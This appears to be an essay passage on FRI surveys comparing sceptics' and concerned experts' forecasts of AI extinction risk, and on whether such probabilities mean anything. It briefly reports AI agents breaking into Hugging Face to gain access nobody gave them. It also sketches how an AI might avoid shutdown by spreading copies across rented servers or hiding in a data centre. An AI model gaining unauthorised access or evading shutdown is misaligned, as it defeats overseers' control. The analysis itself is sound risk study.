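Superforecasters and experts have both underestimated some of the progress in AI. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the experts expected it in 2030. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached a gold-medal score in July 2025, about ten years earlier than the superforecasters expected and five years earlier than the experts did.

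FRI now regularly asks experts, superforecasters and the public for measurable predictions about AI and checks them as they fall due. A Bloomberg article, published in Greek by insider.gr, calls these surveys the best attempt at forecasting AI that its writers know of. The article concludes that AI will probably not kill us all but that the odds are still worrying.

The mistaken Olympiad forecasts count against the sceptics' argument that 2100 is too soon for AI to become dangerous. They are much weaker evidence against the rest of the sceptics' case. Fast progress in mathematics does not show that AI will develop goals that lead it to kill people, that killing everyone would be easy, or that governments would fail to react.

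The best crux of 2023 is still unresolved, with about four years left. The break-in at Hugging Face shows that agents can sometimes get access that nobody gave them, which bears on the condition about acquiring resources. It does not show that they could set up lasting copies of themselves or keep running despite attempts to shut them down. "Avoiding shutdown" could also mean very different things. An AI that rents servers from several companies, so that one copy can replace another, needs much less skill than one that breaks into a guarded data centre and hides there.

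Another of FRI's questions may be closer to a "yes". FRI asked whether developers would try to disable or destroy an AI that had cost at least $10 million after it showed power-seeking behaviour, such as hacking on its own initiative. OpenAI moved to contain the agents that broke into Hugging Face, though it is debatable whether this amounts to disabling the model. In 2023 the median sceptic gave such an event a 5% chance and the median concerned participant 30%. If it happened, the sceptic expected to move only to a 0.20% estimate of the risk from AI, and the concerned participant expected to be at 30%. By their own forecasts, the incident would not have brought their estimates together.

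Participants may have misjudged how much events would change their own estimates. In 2023 the concerned generally said that new AI policies would not change their estimates much, yet three of them became less worried within weeks when policymakers started paying attention. Some sceptics may likewise have found a real break-in more disturbing than a ten-minute question about one. FRI could check by asking the same 22 people the same questions now.

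### Whether the numbers mean anything

Many people think nobody should put a probability on extinction. LeCun calls all such figures wild guesses. Talking Points Memo criticises AI insiders for giving probabilities with no framework for working them out, and compares this to venture capitalists funding ten far-fetched plans in the hope that one succeeds. Even Geoffrey Hinton, who told the BBC that 10% was "not unreasonable", added that nobody really knows how to make a sensible estimate (Harford, 2026, *The problem with P(doom)*).

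The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who helped to run the FRI project, made experts accountable by having them predict something measurable by a fixed date and then waiting to see who was right. Harford explains that this usual remedy fails for extinction, because nobody would be left to check a prediction that came true.

Reaching 2100 without an existential catastrophe caused by AI would also be only weak evidence about which group forecast better. The sceptics' median forecast implies a 99.88% chance of that outcome and the concerned group's implies 80%, a ratio of only 1.25 to 1. Someone who had thought the two forecasts equally credible should then be about 56% confident that the sceptics' was the better one.

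A forecast can also change meaning as people repeat it. Evan Hubinger wrote that the chance of AI killing everyone was above 10% "within the next decade", which runs to 2036. Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) gives his wording, but the summary at the top uses "this decade", which would leave only about a third of the time.

FRI's own data provide some of the best evidence for the objection. When the concerned spent ten minutes on the question about two AI disasters, their median estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe if the disasters happened was 37%. When they spent an hour on nearly the same question, it was 17%, lower than their estimate without any disasters. Individual answers to the longer version ranged from 6% to 90%. At the start of the project, the highest estimate among the sceptics was 30 million times the lowest. Rosenberg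 and colleagues say there is no evidence that anyone can forecast technology well over such long periods, and most research on good forecasters covers events less than two years away.

Forecasters can reply that they can test themselves on losses smaller than extinction. Harford describes a new project involving Tetlock, the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, in which AI systems estimate the chance that AI will cause losses of different sizes, from a billion pounds or a thousand lives up to a tenth of the world's population. People can check the forecasts of smaller losses against what happens. The AI systems put the chance of the largest loss at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050. They put the chance of a loss that large from any cause at 8.5% by 2050.

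The 2030 questions could also help show which group predicts AI better. The median concerned participant gave METR's finding a 25% chance and the median sceptic 1%, so a "yes" would favour the concerned by 25 to 1. A "no" would favour the sceptics by only about 1.3 to 1, but many such results together could be informative. This is close to Pinker's request that people bet on things they can verify. It would not prove that the more accurate group was right about 2100, because someone who is good at predicting what AI will do may still be bad at predicting whether it will kill everyone.

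Forecasters can also say that refusing to give a number does not avoid the judgement. A government that lets a company train a more powerful model is acting as if the danger is acceptably small, even if no minister names a figure. A number at least lets other people check whether it fits with the forecaster's other beliefs. Rosenberg and colleagues dropped 13 conditional forecasts, about 2% of the total, because they were logically inconsistent. Nobody could have caught those mistakes if the forecasters had used phrases like "a real possibility" instead of numbers.

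The forecasts show what people believe and what would change their minds, but they don't measure the danger. It would be foolish to adopt a policy because the risk was estimated at 20% and drop it because someone revised the estimate to 15%. The difference between one in a million and one in ten matters much more, and the forecasts can at least show who believes which. One sceptic thought governments should respond the same way to a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity as to a 25% chance, because both are far too high. On that view, people could agree on a policy without agreeing on the probability.

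### Timing, definitions and evidence

Much of the disagreement between FRI's two groups is about timing. They have similar expectations of what AI will be able to do this century but disagree about when it will become more powerful than people. They also gave different odds of many events happening by 2030.

Some of the disagreement depends on definitions. If people always followed the advice of loyal AIs, a forecaster could say that AI had displaced humans as the main force in the world, or that humans were still in charge and had better advisers. Two people who expected the same future could therefore differ by centuries in the dates they gave FRI for when AI would displace humans.

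The disagreement about how far to trust a theory is separate from disagreements about forecasts and definitions. Yael and Blake could agree on what "avoiding shutdown" means, see the same test results in 2030 and still react differently, because Yael already has a theory in which that ability leads to disaster and Blake does not trust theories of that kind. Researchers could study this by collecting old arguments about new technologies, hiding what happened later, and asking both groups to judge the arguments. If one group was consistently better at telling sound arguments from false alarms, the other would have a reason to change how it reasons about AI.
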